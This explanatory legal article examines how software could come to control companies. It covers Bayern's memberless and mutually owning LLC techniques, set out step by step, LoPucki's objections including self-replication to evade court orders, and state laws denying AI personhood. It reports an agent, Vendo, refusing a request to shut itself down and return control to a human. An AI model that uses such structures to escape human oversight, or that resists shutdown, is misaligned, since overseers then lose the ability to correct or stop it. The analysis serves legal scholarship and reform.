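# Legal controls on companies run by artificial intelligence: formation, ownership and dissolution

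## Legal entities and how software can come to run one

In a company run by artificial intelligence, software makes the business decisions that human managers would otherwise make. The software has no legal standing, so it cannot own a shop, sign a lease or sue a supplier, but a company can. Legal scholars have therefore argued since 2014 about whether software can take control of a company and whether the law should allow it. Most of the relevant rules come from company law, property law and the law of trusts, which are much older than the software, and a few come from new statutes about AI.

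### What a legal person can do

A legal person is anything that the law treats as able to hold rights and duties in its own name. Every human being is one, and lawyers call human beings "natural persons" to distinguish them from organisations. A legal entity is an organisation, such as a corporation, that the law treats as a person separate from its owners. In *Algorithmic Entities*, the UCLA law professor Lynn LoPucki (2018) gives ships, animals, trees and trademarks as examples of things that people talk about as if they acted but that are not legal entities. A computer program is not a legal entity either. The law regards it as property, however capable it is.

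Only legal persons can own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. In *Autonomous Organizations* (2021), the Florida State University law professor Shawn Bayern argues that a robot cannot hold the title to a house but might still control a company that does. He writes that a hundred lawyers asked whether a robot can buy a house would probably all say no. He thinks they would be right about formal ownership but wrong about what a robot could do in practice.

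The company form at the centre of the argument is the limited liability company, or LLC, a flexible American form. Suppose that Rosa and Tom want to run a coffee cart. They file a short document with a US state, pay a fee, and Harbor Cart LLC exists. Rosa puts in $15,000 and Tom $5,000, and they become its members, which is the name for an LLC's owners. They also sign an operating agreement, the private contract that sets the company's internal rules. Theirs makes Rosa the manager, gives her three quarters of the profit and requires both signatures on any purchase above $3,000. (A manager need not be a member; they could have hired an outsider.)

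From then on the cart, the bank account and the contract with the coffee roaster belong to Harbor Cart LLC. The company can sue the roaster for delivering stale beans, and the roaster can sue the company if it stops paying. The company can also outlive its founders. When Rosa dies, Harbor Cart LLC still owns the cart, which does not pass to her children because she never owned it. The company still owes the roaster, and Tom can find another manager.

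Under limited liability, a company's members ordinarily risk only what they put into it. Suppose the cart's boiler bursts and an injured customer wins $80,000 from the company, which has $20,000. The customer can collect the $20,000 but ordinarily cannot take the members' houses or savings to cover the other $60,000. However, a person whose own carelessness caused the injury remains liable for it, and a court can sometimes hold owners or controllers liable for the company's debts, which lawyers call veil piercing.

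Software can come to run an LLC through the company's operating agreement. LLC statutes mostly supply default rules, many of which the members can replace by contract. Bayern (2019), in *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law*, called the result "an amazingly flexible structure". Rosa and Tom could agree, for instance, that the company will buy its beans from whichever supplier a price-comparison program picks each Monday. The program would still have no rights, but its output would determine what the company does because the members have bound themselves to follow it. Bayern argued more generally in *The Implications of Modern Business–Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems* (2017) that an enforceable agreement can give legal effect to whatever state an algorithm is in. If the agreement required the company to follow a program's output for every decision,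 software would be running the company.

### Tool, manager or sole controller

People use the phrase "AI-run company" for at least three arrangements, and the legal questions differ a good deal between them.

Often the software is just a tool of human managers. Automated trading is an extreme case, since the programs move huge sums with very little oversight. *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (Bayern, 2014) mentions the "Flash Crash" of 2010, when the American stock market briefly lost almost ten percent of its value. But nobody thinks of a trading program as owning the money, because the accounts are in the names of people or companies. The people behind those accounts chose the program's task, take its profits and can switch it off.

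Software can also manage a business that humans own. The best-known example is Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco that an AI agent named Luna has run since April 10, 2026. The company behind it, Andon Labs, tests whether AI agents can operate real businesses. According to The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026), a reprint from The New York Times, the founders Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, put $100,000 in a bank account and gave Luna a debit card. Luna, which runs on Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.6, was told only to turn a profit. It found painters and contractors, advertised for staff, interviewed applicants, chose the stock and set the prices. It also ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the employee bathroom and then listed them for sale.

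Andon Market's website calls the shop the city's "first AI-owned boutique" and prints a motto signed by Luna as "Owner". In *We interviewed the CEO of Andon Market*, Luna's voice interface gave the journalist Jon Keegan (2026) conflicting answers about who owns it. It said that Luna owns and operates the shop, and later that Andon Labs Inc. fully owns it. Both answers are poor evidence of ownership because they came from a chatbot and not a company filing, but the second must be closer to the truth, because Luna is not a legal person and cannot own property. The founders' names on the lease also support the second answer.

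The claim that Luna runs the shop alone is also somewhat overstated. Nick Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*, reports that Petersson told a Fortune editor that agents like this one run businesses without a single human decision-maker. But Luna told Keegan that major decisions, such as large purchases or a change in opening hours, go to people at Andon Labs for approval. People were also involved in the shop's first dismissal, in August. Alina Maria Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reports that a worker had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier and lost track of it. Andon Labs told Luna to search its memory for the policy and assess whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna recommended dismissal, and staff at the lab reviewed the recommendation and carried it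 out. Andon Labs is the workers' formal employer and guarantees their pay.

Luna has a lot of day-to-day control, but Andon Labs can take it back at any time by cancelling the card or switching off the agent. Holly Quinn (2026), in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*, still described the shop as operating on November 19. This arrangement is fairly easy to handle legally, because a landlord, an unpaid supplier or a labour inspector can pursue a human-owned company whose people can give orders to the software.

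Without those people, a company has no human owner or controller. Under LoPucki's strict test, the algorithm must make the entity's decisions without human participation. A human may have written the algorithm but must no longer be able to modify it. Companies that meet the test are algorithmic entities, meaning legal entities controlled by software that no human can overrule in the ordinary course.

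Ownership and control are separate questions here, though people often run them together. A 2021 post on Columbia Law School's corporate law blog, CLS Blue Sky Blog's *What Can Autonomous Corporations Teach Us About Legal Personhood?* (2021), describes autonomous entities as corporations "not controlled or perhaps not even owned by humans", and the "perhaps" is doing real work. Having no owner is nothing new in itself. California lets a nonprofit corporation exist without any members, and its board of directors, who are human, then makes the decisions and picks its own successors. Conversely, a human could in principle own a company on paper after signing away every power to interfere with the software. What worries critics is the loss of any human who can step in. An owner matters mainly because an owner can usually replace the manager. (Whether an LLC can really lose its last human member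 and carry on is a contested point of law.)

### The case for preventing algorithmic entities

LoPucki argues that controlling an entity gives software an identity, and that this identity makes it dangerous in a new way. His example is a program that encrypts people's files and demands a ransom. The program needs no company to commit the crime, and it may not need one to collect payment in bitcoin. But it runs into trouble when it tries to use the money, because without a company it cannot lease a building, open a bank account, contract with a legitimate business or sue anyone. It could pose as a human, but creating a false identity takes fraud, the identity could always be discovered to be false, and someone will eventually want to meet the person. A company is lawful and familiar, and nobody is surprised when it sends a different employee each time. LoPucki put the cost of a new company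 at as little as seventy dollars. Through it, the software can trade, accumulate wealth and spend money on politics.

Keeping software out of companies would therefore not stop criminal software. By LoPucki's own account, it would confine such software to the underworld, where business is slow and risky. That aim is more modest than eliminating the threat, and probably more realistic.

LoPucki offers five motives for setting up a company and then giving up all control of it: terrorism, steering benefits to a person or cause, making a mark on the world (such as through a charity that cannot drift from its founder's wishes), curiosity, and escape from liability. The last seems the most likely to tempt ordinary businesspeople. If a founder tells the software to maximise returns and gives up control, and the software later arranges a crime, prosecutors may be unable to prove that the founder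 intended it. They might have to settle for a lesser charge of recklessness in launching the software-run company.

Cost was another obstacle in 2018. LoPucki thought a simple vending-machine business could run on a computer worth a few hundred dollars, but a complex business might need something like IBM's question-answering system Watson, on hardware costing $500,000 to $1 million. That barrier has mostly gone. Luna runs a whole shop on a commercially available model, and the entire business started with $100,000. A company with no human backer still needs income to pay its bills. Andon Market lost $13,000 in its first weeks and, Stan reports, had made no profit by August. Petersson says the vending machines do much better, so much so that he doubts humans could improve on them much.

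The article then makes four claims about company law:

1. Algorithms can lawfully have exclusive control of American LLCs and of most other kinds of entity in most countries.
2. Entities can swap one country's or state's rules for another's quickly and easily, by migrating.
3. Governments, particularly in the United States, cannot find out who controls the entities they charter, and so cannot tell which ones have non-human controllers.
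4. Because governments compete to sell charters and entities can move so easily, it is virtually impossible for any one government to regulate algorithmic control.

### Bayern's case for tolerating them

In the 2014 essay, Bayern observed that Bitcoin lets a program hold value without a bank, since anyone with the cryptographic key can spend the coins without an institution checking their identity. Software could therefore control wealth in practice whether or not the law approved. Bayern suggested that an LLC with no members would be "a useful legal structure" for such a system, but added that it was too early for definite opinions about what the law ought to be. His main example is a network of vending machines whose software pays people to install and restock them, buying their labour as an input just as it buys disk space. A company would give workers and suppliers an ordinary contracting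 party that they could sue.

Bayern later went further. LoPucki quotes him as seeing "few systematic downsides" in permitting memberless entities, and says he wanted the law to allow experiments without regulating them first. The argument is that such an entity adds very little, because software can already do nearly everything a company can if one willing legal person signs documents according to its output. Companies already own most AI systems, and the humans in charge may give those systems as much control as they please. On this view, algorithmic entities are a matter for private law, the everyday law of contracts and organisations, and call for no special alarm.

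LoPucki replies that the collaborator is precisely what keeps the arrangement safe, and gives three reasons.

One is ruthlessness. Software without sympathy would carry on where almost any human controller would stop. This seems the weakest of the three, because it depends heavily on how developers train the software. Luna issued warnings and arranged extra training for months before recommending that dismissal, and Petersson thought that a human boss would probably have acted much sooner. When journalists at Fortune tested another Andon Labs agent, Vendo, it refused to procure firearms, even when one of them produced a forged letter of authorisation. These supervised experiments with well-behaved commercial models show that ruthlessness is not automatic, but they can't rule out a ruthless company that somebody builds on purpose.

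A better argument is that algorithmic entities are harder to deter. The state can threaten a human controller with prison, and friends and colleagues can also apply pressure, but an algorithmic entity risks only its assets. Lichtenberg reports that in the Fortune test, a staff member asked Vendo to terminate itself and hand control back to a human, and Vendo refused. The staff member had no authority over Vendo, so refusing may have been correct, and Andon Labs could have shut it down anyway. Nobody would ordinarily have the authority to shut down an algorithmic entity.

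The remaining reason is replication. Software can form a second company and copy itself into it, and a court order against one copy leaves the other untouched. LoPucki imagines ten jurisdictions, each with a ninety percent chance of banning algorithmic entities. An entity with a copy in each would expect one to survive. (That is an average. If the ten decisions were independent, the chance of at least one survivor would be about 65 percent.)

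Bayern and LoPucki disagree about whether having a human who obeys the software is much different from having no human at all. Bayern is right that the two arrangements ordinarily look identical from outside. But they differ when something goes wrong, because a human collaborator can get frightened, receive a subpoena or change their mind. LoPucki therefore has the stronger argument on this point, though it supports a narrower conclusion than his article draws. It justifies requiring a human who can intervene, but doesn't settle how much the software may do while that human watches.

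### Where the law can intervene

The law could control a company like Harbor Cart LLC at several points. At formation, the state could reject a filing for a company that has no human behind it. Management rules decide who may run the business. A statute can require a human director, or it can let an AI agent serve as manager, as a Delaware draft bill would. Ownership rules determine who may be a member, whether the company may continue without one, and whether software could own the cart directly. Identification rules matter because a ban on non-human control does little if officials can't find out who is behind the name on the form. Relocation matters because a company could try to avoid all these rules by re-registering in another state or country, possibly without moving the cart.

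The last stage is dissolution, the legal end of the company's business, in which someone pays its debts and distributes what is left. For Harbor Cart LLC, the remainder goes to Rosa and Tom. A company without members has no one to receive it, so the law would also need a rule for who gets the money, and a court would need a way to remove the money from the software's control.

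## Forming a company that has no human owner

LoPucki's claim that software can lawfully have sole control of an American LLC builds on articles that Bayern published in 2014 and 2015. Bayern argued that a lawyer could already set up such a company under existing LLC statutes. This argument is about what the statutes permit, so it could be correct even if the result is a bad idea. A legislature that disliked the result could change the statutes.

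### The four steps

Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, gives the method as follows:

1. A founder forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The founder has the company adopt an operating agreement under which it will act as a program decides.
3. The founder transfers to the company the machines that the program runs on and any rights in the software.
4. The founder withdraws, which leaves the company with no members.

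The company still owns its property and can sue and make contracts, but no human has a vote in it. The program that runs it does not have to be very intelligent. One of Bayern's examples is a broker of online storage that takes payment in cryptocurrency. Such a program would need some way to hire a lawyer, since a court can enter judgment against a defendant that never answers. The founder could put a lawyer on retainer at the start, authorized only to defend lawsuits.

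Forming an LLC with one member is uncontroversial today. Lawyers a few generations ago regarded the one-person company as a loophole, a history that Bayern emphasizes. No one doubts that an LLC can own computers and software.

An LLC can bind itself to a program because it has so little fixed structure. According to Bayern (2021), modern statutes create "a legal entity that is governed only or mainly by an operating agreement". Delaware's LLC Act declares a policy of giving "the maximum effect to the principle of freedom of contract". An operating agreement can therefore make a program's output binding on the company, as with Rosa and Tom's choice of bean supplier. Bayern, Burri and colleagues call this the "algorithm-agreement equivalence principle" in *Company Law and Autonomous Systems*. People must be able to verify afterwards what the program decided, and a log of its decisions would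 presumably be enough.

A corporation is less suitable than an LLC for a company with no human owner. The Model Business Corporation Act, which many states have adopted in some form, requires human directors and a charter that provides for shares with full voting rights, while LLC statutes typically require neither.

The trouble starts when the founder withdraws, which the statute calls "dissociation". According to the blog post *In Nevada, LLC Membership May Survive The Grave*, a member who dissociates under California's LLC law loses the right to vote and to take part in management. But under the default rules of the uniform act on which California's law is based, members and former members share distributions equally, so a founder who wants to leave completely also has to use the agreement to give up that share.

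### The ninety-day rule

The Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act is a model statute that the Uniform Law Commission, a national drafting body, offers to the states. Several states had adopted it by 2014, according to Bayern. Under Section 701, the events that dissolve a company include "the passage of 90 consecutive days during which the company has no members". On its face, this defeats the plan to leave a company without members, because the company would have to start winding up three months after the founder left.

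The answer depends on whether the ninety-day rule is a default rule, which the operating agreement can replace, or a mandatory rule, which binds the company whatever its members agree. The uniform act lists the rules that an agreement may not override in section 110(c) of the 2006 text and section 105(c) of the current one. The list includes a member's right to ask a court to dissolve the company for fraud, oppression or illegality, but not the ninety-day rule. "Perhaps this is an oversight," Bayern wrote in 2014, but it seemed to follow that a founder could set up an LLC that would continue forever without members.

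The drafters probably meant to let members change the ninety-day rule. The Commission revised the act in 2013, and its official comment on section 701 treats everything in the section as a default rule except dissolution by a court and dissolution by state officials. It is less clear whether the drafters expected anyone to abolish the ninety-day rule altogether, but nothing in the text limits the change. The revision also lets a company with no members avoid dissolution if, before the ninety days are up, the people entitled to most of its distributions agree to bring in a new member.

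Short gaps without members are quite ordinary. Bayern's example is an LLC that holds a family's assets. When one parent dies, the other becomes the only member, and when that parent dies too, the children have thirty days in which to elect to become members. For up to thirty days nobody owns the company, and a judge would hardly conclude that it had vanished. In the family's case, however, a human owner is on the way. That difference matters in states whose statutes use other wording:

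| Statute | If the company has no members | What keeps it alive |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform act, § 701(a)(3) | It dissolves after 90 consecutive days | A new member, or an agreement that changes the rule |
| New York, § 701(a)(4) | It dissolves, subject to a 180-day window | The last member's legal representative agrees to continue it with a new member |
| Nevada, NRS 86.491 | It dissolves, subject to a 180-day window | The last member's personal representative steps in |
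| Delaware, § 18-801(a)(4) | It dissolves, subject to a 90-day window | The last member's representative steps in, or someone joins under a clause in the agreement |

All four statutes let the operating agreement change the number of days. New York allows any "other period as is provided for in the operating agreement". The Nevada text, which FindLaw gives as current on January 1, 2025, similarly allows "such other period provided in the articles of organization or operating agreement". But changing the number does different things in different states. Under the uniform act the members can simply switch the rule off. In New York, Nevada and Delaware a company without members needs somebody to come forward, and a longer window only gives that person more time. (Public.Law's *NRS 86.491* shows the structure clearly: the company must dissolve unless one of the listed rescues happens within the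 period.)

A founder could give the company a thousand years to replace its last member, but a New York judge would then have to read a clause meant to rescue companies as permission to leave this one without members indefinitely. Bayern relies on both New York law and the uniform act, but the argument is noticeably stronger under the uniform act. He calls Virginia perhaps the clearest case. Its statute provides for an LLC that has "no members as of the commencement of its existence" and, as he read it in 2019, sets no default deadline for finding a replacement when the last member leaves.

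### Is an empty LLC still an LLC?

LoPucki called this reading of the New York and uniform acts "questionable with respect to both statutes" and cited blog posts by the lawyer Matthew Scherer, who had argued that an LLC can have no members only for brief periods. Scherer expanded the posts into a law review article, *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018).

New York defines an LLC as "an unincorporated organization of one or more persons". From this Scherer inferred, in a line that Bayern quotes, that "an LLC ceases to be an LLC once it becomes memberless". But the definition applies "unless the context otherwise requires", and New York's dissolution section provides for companies that temporarily have no members, which would make little sense if they had already ceased to exist. The Uniform Law Commission has also told its drafters since 1953 to keep substantive rules out of definitions.

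Bayern fairly clearly has the better argument here, because he has shown that an LLC survives the departure of its last member. But his claim that it can survive indefinitely still depends on the clause that overrides the deadline.

Scherer also argued that the uniform act requires every LLC to be run either by its members or by managers, so a company with neither cannot qualify. But the act defines a member-managed company as any company that is not manager-managed, so a company with no members and no managers counts as member-managed, odd as that sounds. Scherer took the pronouns in New York's statute, which calls a manager "him or her", as another sign that the legislature wanted human beings in ultimate control. This is weak evidence, because companies have managed other companies in New York for decades.

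Bayern also points out that several legislatures deliberately allowed LLCs to start without members. Lawyers use the option to create "shelf" companies, which sit unused until a client needs one. He concedes that a shelf company is different from a business run by software. Shelf companies show that legislators had thought about LLCs without members, but give very little indication of whether legislators would have accepted one that stayed that way permanently.

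### Two companies that own each other

The other technique avoids this dispute. A footnote in *The Implications of Modern Business–Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems*, first published in 2015, describes it. The founder creates two LLCs, makes each a member of the other, and then leaves both. Each company then has exactly one member. American law lets one company be a member of another, so the no-member rule does not apply.

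LoPucki doubted the memberless version but accepted that this one works under both the New York and the uniform acts. He called the pair a "dyad".

Suppose that P, a programmer, wants to cut loose a service that brokers online storage, in a state that has adopted the uniform act.

1. On March 1, 2027, P forms company A and company B and becomes the only member of each. Nothing in the uniform act prevents this, although a state that insisted on a human manager could stop P here.
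2. On March 8, both companies adopt operating agreements under which they do whatever the program decides. A court could in theory hold that such an agreement is too indefinite to enforce.
3. On March 15, P transfers the program, two servers and $40,000 to A. An LLC may own all of these. (If P had unpaid debts, P's creditors might be able to attack the transfer.)
4. On March 22, A admits B as a member and B admits A. Corporation statutes restrict this kind of cross-ownership, but LLC statutes generally don't.
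5. On April 1, P withdraws from both companies. The no-member rule would stop P if either company were now empty, and neither is.

If P had formed only company A, the ninety days would have started when P left. A would have dissolved on June 30, 2027, unless its agreement overrode the rule. Under New York's default period, the deadline for rescuing A would have been September 28.

Extending the corporate restriction to LLCs would probably not prevent this arrangement. Delaware law and the model act ordinarily bar a subsidiary from voting any shares it holds in its parent corporation, because the parent's directors could otherwise use those votes to keep themselves in office. But the rule takes away only the votes, and Bayern notes that neither LLC in the pair needs to vote for the arrangement to work. The operating agreements already require each company to follow the program.

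The founder's instructions may not keep the software in check. By default, the only member of an LLC can rewrite its operating agreement at any time. B is the only member of A and the program runs B, so the program can amend the agreement that defines its powers unless P's agreements forbid it. A single memberless company has no member who could consent to an amendment, so it is more rigid and, in this respect, perhaps a little safer.

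### Members who cannot interfere

Even a strict requirement of human members might achieve little. Bayern imagines an LLC with 1,000 members, scattered around the world and chosen largely at random, each of whom accepts a small payment to join. The operating agreement requires 990 of them to agree before anyone can change anything. Twenty members also promise, for another small payment, to vote no every time. That leaves at most 980 possible votes in favour, so no proposal can ever pass. (Eleven paid objectors would have been enough.)

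A less dramatic version needs only four people who support the project. They all remain members, their agreement requires unanimous consent to interfere with the program, and they sign separate contracts promising not to interfere or seek to dissolve the company. The company would have human owners but would still be an algorithmic entity in practice.

Bayern contrasts this with a founder who stays on as the sole member to satisfy the statute. That arrangement is fragile because the founder could rewrite the agreement at any time and take the money. With four members, any one can block the other three. The main legal risk is that a member asks a court to dissolve the company because it is deadlocked, but judges seldom grant such requests.

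Investigators can at least question the four supporters, who might know where the program runs. The cross-owned pair has no such people once P has gone, so it is the more worrying design, even though day-to-day control is the same.

### What a court would do

A judge might refuse to enforce an agreement because it defers to software. The law professor Lauren Scholz has argued that such contracts may be too indefinite, although she was not writing about this technique. Bayern replies that courts enforce far vaguer agreements and that the founder can make this one as definite as necessary.

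For a program with fixed rules, such as one that always buys from the cheapest supplier, he seems clearly right. A general-purpose AI agent is a harder case, because nobody can work out in advance what it will decide, and it may decide differently in identical circumstances. But the company could record each decision, and a judge would then know exactly what the agreement required.

A more practical difficulty is that no human party remains to enforce the agreement after P leaves. Suppose that A hires a bookkeeper who ignores the program and empties the bank account. The company has no members who could complain, and it can sue only if the program detects the theft and hires a lawyer. The agreement gives the program the right to decide, but the program has to rely on the people it hires to enforce that right.

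The broadest objection is that legislatures wrote LLC statutes for human businesses. Scherer thought that courts would therefore reject Bayern's result as absurd, whatever the literal text allowed. The premise about legislatures is hard to dispute. An article on the technology news site Technical.ly accepts that memberless LLCs make companies run by AI possible, but says legislators "probably weren't thinking of AI" when they wrote these laws. Bayern would not follow a statute's literal wording to a bad result, but he denies that this result is bad enough to justify ignoring the text.

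Bayern's main illustration is a robot that controls a memberless LLC. The company buys a house for $350,000. Eight months later, when the house is worth $390,000, the neighbours discover that a robot controls the company and sue. Bayern asks what wrong they have suffered and what a court could sensibly do for them. He also asks whether the seller should get the house back and keep the money too, or whether the state should auction it. By the time anyone brings a case, the company may have made millions of transactions that a court could not fairly undo.

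The example is effective against the neighbours, who probably have no claim, but it is weaker as a general defence because dissolving a company doesn't require a court to undo anything, including the sale. Someone would sell the house at the current price and wind up the company like any other, although the law would need a rule for the money left over. A case also doesn't require an injured neighbour, since Bayern accepts that the state might act to dissolve the company.

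Under modern statutes, a dissolved company continues to exist while it winds up its affairs, which can take years. Scherer had quoted a 1934 New York appellate decision under which a dissolved corporation suffers "utter extinction", but Bayern points out that the state's highest court reversed it the following year. A dissolved company can still sue, and people who are not members may wind it up. Bayern concludes that an algorithm could control the company even during the winding up. A dissolution rule that does not name a human liquidator could therefore leave the software in charge of liquidating the company.

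Bayern's 2019 essay cites no court ruling on either technique, and no court is known to have ruled on one since. The statutory text would help a judge less in stopping a cross-owned pair than in stopping a single company with no members, but the facts might help more. Two companies that own each other and have no human investors look like a device for avoiding the no-member rule, and judges are used to examining the substance behind such devices. Under the uniform act, a founder who openly overrides the ninety-day rule is at least using a freedom that the drafters granted.

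Bayern needs only one favourable jurisdiction, because other states ordinarily leave a company's internal organisation to the law of the place that formed it. A string of defeats elsewhere would not settle the question for a company formed in Virginia, for instance. (German, Swiss and English law raise similar questions about memberless companies, with different obstacles.)

### Amendments that would close the routes

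The memberless route is the easiest to close. A state that uses the uniform act could add the ninety-day rule to the rules that an operating agreement may not override. New York, Nevada and Delaware could delete the words that let an agreement set a different period, or cap the period at, say, one year. The family company would keep its thirty days. The same amendment should require a human to wind up the company.

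To deal with cross-ownership, the statute could exclude from the count of members any member that the company owns or controls, directly or indirectly. A and B would then each have no members that count, and the ninety days would run against both. Without the word "indirectly", P could avoid the rule by arranging three companies in a ring, with A owning B, B owning C and C owning A.

A blunter alternative is to require that every chain of ownership end in a human being. This would catch a ring whose companies were in several states, but it would also catch the subsidiaries of charities that lawfully have no members. The statute would need an exception for organisations with human directors. (Delaware's draft bill for software-run companies takes a different approach and requires a single owner.)

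Legislatures cannot solve the problem of members who have given up their power with a small amendment. They could guarantee that a majority of members may always replace the manager or amend the agreement. This would restore human control but also override the supermajority clauses that ordinary investors use to protect themselves from each other. Limiting the guarantee to companies whose agreements hand decisions to software would do much less damage, but it would be difficult to enforce. LLCs generally do not file their operating agreements with the state, so officials would seldom know which companies the rule covered. A dishonest founder could also invent a member.

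## Laws that deny legal personhood to AI

Bayern's techniques need a company because software is not a legal person, even where no statute says so. Most lawyers follow the American scholar John Chipman Gray's 1909 definition, which depends only on whether the law gives something rights and duties, and no law gives software any. *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, by the law professor Matthew Liebman (2026), reports one purported exception. In 2017 Saudi Arabia announced at a technology investment conference that it had made a robot named Sophia a citizen. This was probably a publicity stunt, given the setting and the government's failure to release any documents.

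Gray's definition contains no test of intelligence or consciousness. A legislature could therefore make software a legal person by statute, and a court could conceivably do so in a single case. The best-known proposal came from the European Parliament, which in February 2017 asked the European Commission to consider giving the most sophisticated robots the status of "electronic persons". The aim was to secure compensation by making the robot itself responsible for damage it caused. More than 150 experts signed an open letter against the idea, and the Commission never proposed it. By October 2020 the Parliament had resolved that AI systems have no legal personality.

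Since 2022, four American states have passed laws declaring that AI, and sometimes other things, cannot be a legal person. Liebman calls such laws nonpersonhood statutes.

### The four state laws

Idaho was the first state to deny legal personhood to AI by law. In February 2022 Tammy Nichols, a Republican member of the Idaho House, introduced a bill to deny personhood to "environmental elements, artificial intelligence, animals, and inanimate objects". AI was a minor part of the bill. Nichols told a Senate committee that the agriculture industry had raised the issue because it feared that farm animals would gain legal rights. Her main example involving machines was a planned Texas brothel whose robots, she said, were about to get workers' rights.

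The first draft could be read to deny personhood to human beings, who are animals, and to corporations, which are arguably inanimate objects. Within a week Nichols brought a substitute that limited the ban on animals to "nonhuman" ones and protected companies. Under the final text, AI and the other listed things "shall not be granted personhood in the state of Idaho". A second sentence preserves the status of any corporation "or other legal or business entity" that Idaho law recognized before July 1, 2022.

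Read literally, that date means the sentence protects a company formed in 2021 but not one formed in 2023. If a company is an inanimate object, every Idaho company formed since that date would lack legal personality, which no court would accept. The sensible reading is that the sentence protects the kinds of entity Idaho already recognized by then, including LLCs, no matter when a particular company is formed.

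North Dakota's 2023 bill, as introduced, would have denied personhood to corporations and government bodies as well as AI. It would therefore have prevented all companies in the state, including those run by software. The legislature replaced the prohibition with a general definition of "person", used in reading the state's other statutes, that excludes AI. Liebman does not count this as a nonpersonhood statute because it doesn't forbid anyone to grant personhood.

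Utah's law, which the governor signed on March 20, 2024, is the most carefully drafted of the four. Under it a governmental entity "may not grant legal personhood to, nor recognize legal personhood in" eleven kinds of thing, among them AI, weather and astronomical objects. Governmental entities include courts, the legislature, local governments, and agencies that make rules or decide cases. The statute defines legal personhood as the rights and obligations of an individual or of "a person other than an individual". It therefore rules out a status like a corporation's for software as well as a status like a human being's. (The limit on the legislature is weaker than it looks, because a later legislature can repeal it.)

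Company law received little attention in the debate. Senator Michael Kennedy told a committee that corporations had not received personhood, although Utah's code treats them as persons. In January 2025, the Nonhuman Rights Project, an animal rights group, sued to overturn the statute. A trial court dismissed the case that May, ruling that it was not suitable for a court to decide.

Tennessee has the most recent of these laws. The bill tracker FastDemocracy shows votes of 93 to 2 in the House and 26 to 6 in the Senate, and the measure became Public Chapter 781 in April 2026. It excludes AI, algorithms, software, hardware and "any type of machine" from the meaning of "person" in Tennessee's code. The original text, the Tennessee General Assembly's *Senate Bill 837* (2025), put this exclusion next to a line confirming that corporations, firms and companies are persons.

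The Tennessee sponsors, unlike those in Idaho and Utah, had companies in mind. Their press release, Tennessee House GOP's *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026), gave the appointment of AI chief executives as one reason for the bill, but the law contains no rule about chief executives.

### Bills in other states, and how to count them

Oklahoma's House voted 94 to 2 in March 2026 for a bill to deny AI legal personhood, but the bill stalled in the Senate, according to HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026). The sponsor, Cody Maynard, hopes to bring back some of his AI proposals. Missouri legislators filed several such bills for 2026, including HB 1746, HB 1769, SB 859 and HB 2286, and none is known to have passed before the session ended in May. Wisconsin legislators also introduced a bill, AB 959.

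In September 2026, the Democratic representative Adrielle Camuel announced a bill in Kentucky that would confirm that AI cannot be a person or a shield from criminal liability, according to *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (James, 2026). The second provision, which matters more for ordinary defendants, would prevent people from escaping responsibility for a crime because they used AI to commit it, according to *Kentucky lawmaker wants to ensure AI cannot shield criminals from responsibility* (Buczek, 2026).

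Published counts of these laws vary a lot, mostly because they count different things. Liebman's April 2026 article counts two statutes, Idaho's and Utah's. Tony Rost's essay in The Regulatory Review, *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit*, gives "at least nine" states, but this includes states where legislators had only introduced a bill. It lists Tennessee as pending, which is now out of date. Adding Wisconsin and Kentucky would bring the total to eleven. *The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, November 2026) says that at least four states explicitly prohibit AI personhood. That fits the enacted laws if the definitions in North Dakota and Tennessee count as prohibitions, which is a bit generous.

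The laws and bills also differ in whether they address management:

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Rule on personhood | Bars AI managers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho | In force since July 2022 | Nobody may grant it to AI | No |
| North Dakota | Enacted 2023 | Definition of "person" leaves out AI | No |
| Utah | Enacted 2024 | Government bodies may not grant or recognize it | No |
| Tennessee | Enacted April 2026 | "Person" excludes AI, software and machines | No |
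| Ohio HB 469 | No committee vote known | AI can have no form of it | Yes |
| Missouri HB 1746 | Not known to have passed | AI can have no form of it | Yes |
| Missouri HB 2286 | Not known to have passed | Copies Utah's list | No |

### An AI-run LLC under the short statutes

None of the four enacted laws mentions companies controlled by software. To see whether the laws still apply to them, consider P's companies A and B, which own each other and do whatever a program decides. Suppose P formed A in Utah, and A sues a customer for $6,000 in unpaid storage fees. The customer argues that a Utah court is not allowed to recognize AI as a legal person. The judge's obvious answer is that the plaintiff is A, an LLC, which can sue under Utah's company law, and that the program is not a party to the case.

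The customer's better argument is that A's rights are in effect the program's rights, because no human owns or controls A. Utah's definition supports this argument because it covers the rights of persons other than individuals.

But the program doesn't hold A's rights, though it has a great deal of power over how A uses them. If somebody replaces the program, A still owns the $6,000 claim, and if somebody copies the program into company C, C gets no share of the claim. A court would very probably let the suit go ahead, and A's case would be even stronger in Idaho, where the statute expressly protects business entities.

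On the reading above, Idaho's ban on AI personhood does not conflict with company law, because the ban applies to the software and company law applies to the company. Liebman, however, cites a 2024 article by Linda Halsey, who argued that Idaho should repeal the ban because it conflicts with the legal personality of "autonomous corporations" operated through AI. If it did conflict, the ban would be a much stronger control than it appears.

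Company statutes often provide that a "person" may be a member or manager of an LLC, so the definitions in Tennessee and North Dakota, which exclude software, also help slightly to confirm that software can be neither. This makes almost no difference to P, because the uniform act's own definition of a person already excludes software and P never made the program a member or manager of any company. The operating agreement only obliges A to follow the program's output.

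A legislature could go further and declare that an LLC stops being a legal person once no human can overrule its software, but this would backfire. Suppose such a company owes its landlord $9,000 and has $30,000 in the bank. If it ceased to be a person, the landlord would have nobody to sue and the $30,000 would have no owner. People harmed by an AI-run company need it to be a legal person, at least until its debts are paid. A rule about who may manage the company avoids this problem, and so does a power to dissolve it.

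### Ohio's House Bill 469

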